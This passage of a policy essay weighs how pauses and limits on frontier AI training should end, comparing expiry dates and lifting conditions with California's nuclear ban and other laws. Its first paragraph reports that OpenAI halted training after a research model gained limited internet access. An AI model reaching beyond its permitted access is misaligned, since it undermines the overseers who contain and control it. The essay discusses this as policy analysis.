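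OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and a strong commercial incentive to fix it quickly, so the pause was unlikely to become permanent. That incentive could also lead a company to resume too early, and outsiders can't easily tell whether eleven days was enough.

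California's limit on nuclear power has lasted much longer. In 1976 legislators barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. It never did, and nearly fifty years later the ban was still in force. The condition sounded reasonable, but the companies that wanted to build plants couldn't meet it themselves, and federal officials had little reason to hurry for them. People who opposed nuclear power for other reasons didn't want the condition met. Californians who might have had cheaper or cleaner electricity couldn't know what they had missed, so they didn't campaign for it.

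### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting a limit

If a limit has an expiry date, its supporters have to make the case for it again. Congress banned certain semiautomatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and didn't renew the ban, so it ended in 2004. But legislators can renew a law out of habit. The Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, was originally meant to last ten years, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065.

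Even an imperfect expiry date can be valuable. Suppose a limit would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, a benefit of 5 units in the example. If the limit has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, its expected loss is 6 units, so it isn't worth having. If an expiry date cuts that chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 2 units. The limit would then be worthwhile even if it had a 50 percent chance of expiring too early to prevent anything, because its expected benefit would still be 2.5 units.

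A ban on very large training runs that ends on a fixed date can encourage developers to spend the waiting period buying chips and improving their methods. They might then train a model far more capable than any people have experience with, instead of exploring the unknown a little at a time. Legislators could reduce this danger by raising the permitted size in steps.

Legislators could instead say in advance what has to happen before a limit ends. This ties the limit to the danger rather than to a fixed date, but California's nuclear law shows how this approach can go wrong. The people under the limit should be able to meet the condition themselves, and the law should specify what evidence they need, who will judge it and by what date.

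Christiano's current proposal comes fairly close. As Patel explains, he thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that "they should stop that right now." Companies could work toward a published security standard, and outside experts could test them by trying to break in. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's proposed superintelligence ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support. A developer can't produce a consensus on its own, and nobody has said how many dissenting scientists would prevent one.

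A law could end a limit after two years, or sooner if developers met the stated conditions. Congress could extend the limit only by voting after an independent body had published the evidence. Politics could still influence the vote, but supporters of an extension would have to explain what they had learned since the previous vote.

Expiry dates suit some limits much better than others, which helps resolve their apparent conflict with Postrel's preference for lasting rules. Laws against murder and bans on knowingly helping someone make a pathogen don't need them, because these acts don't become less harmful as people learn more about them. Expiry dates make more sense for a wait between models or a cap on the size of training runs, because these limits respond to something people don't yet know but might learn.
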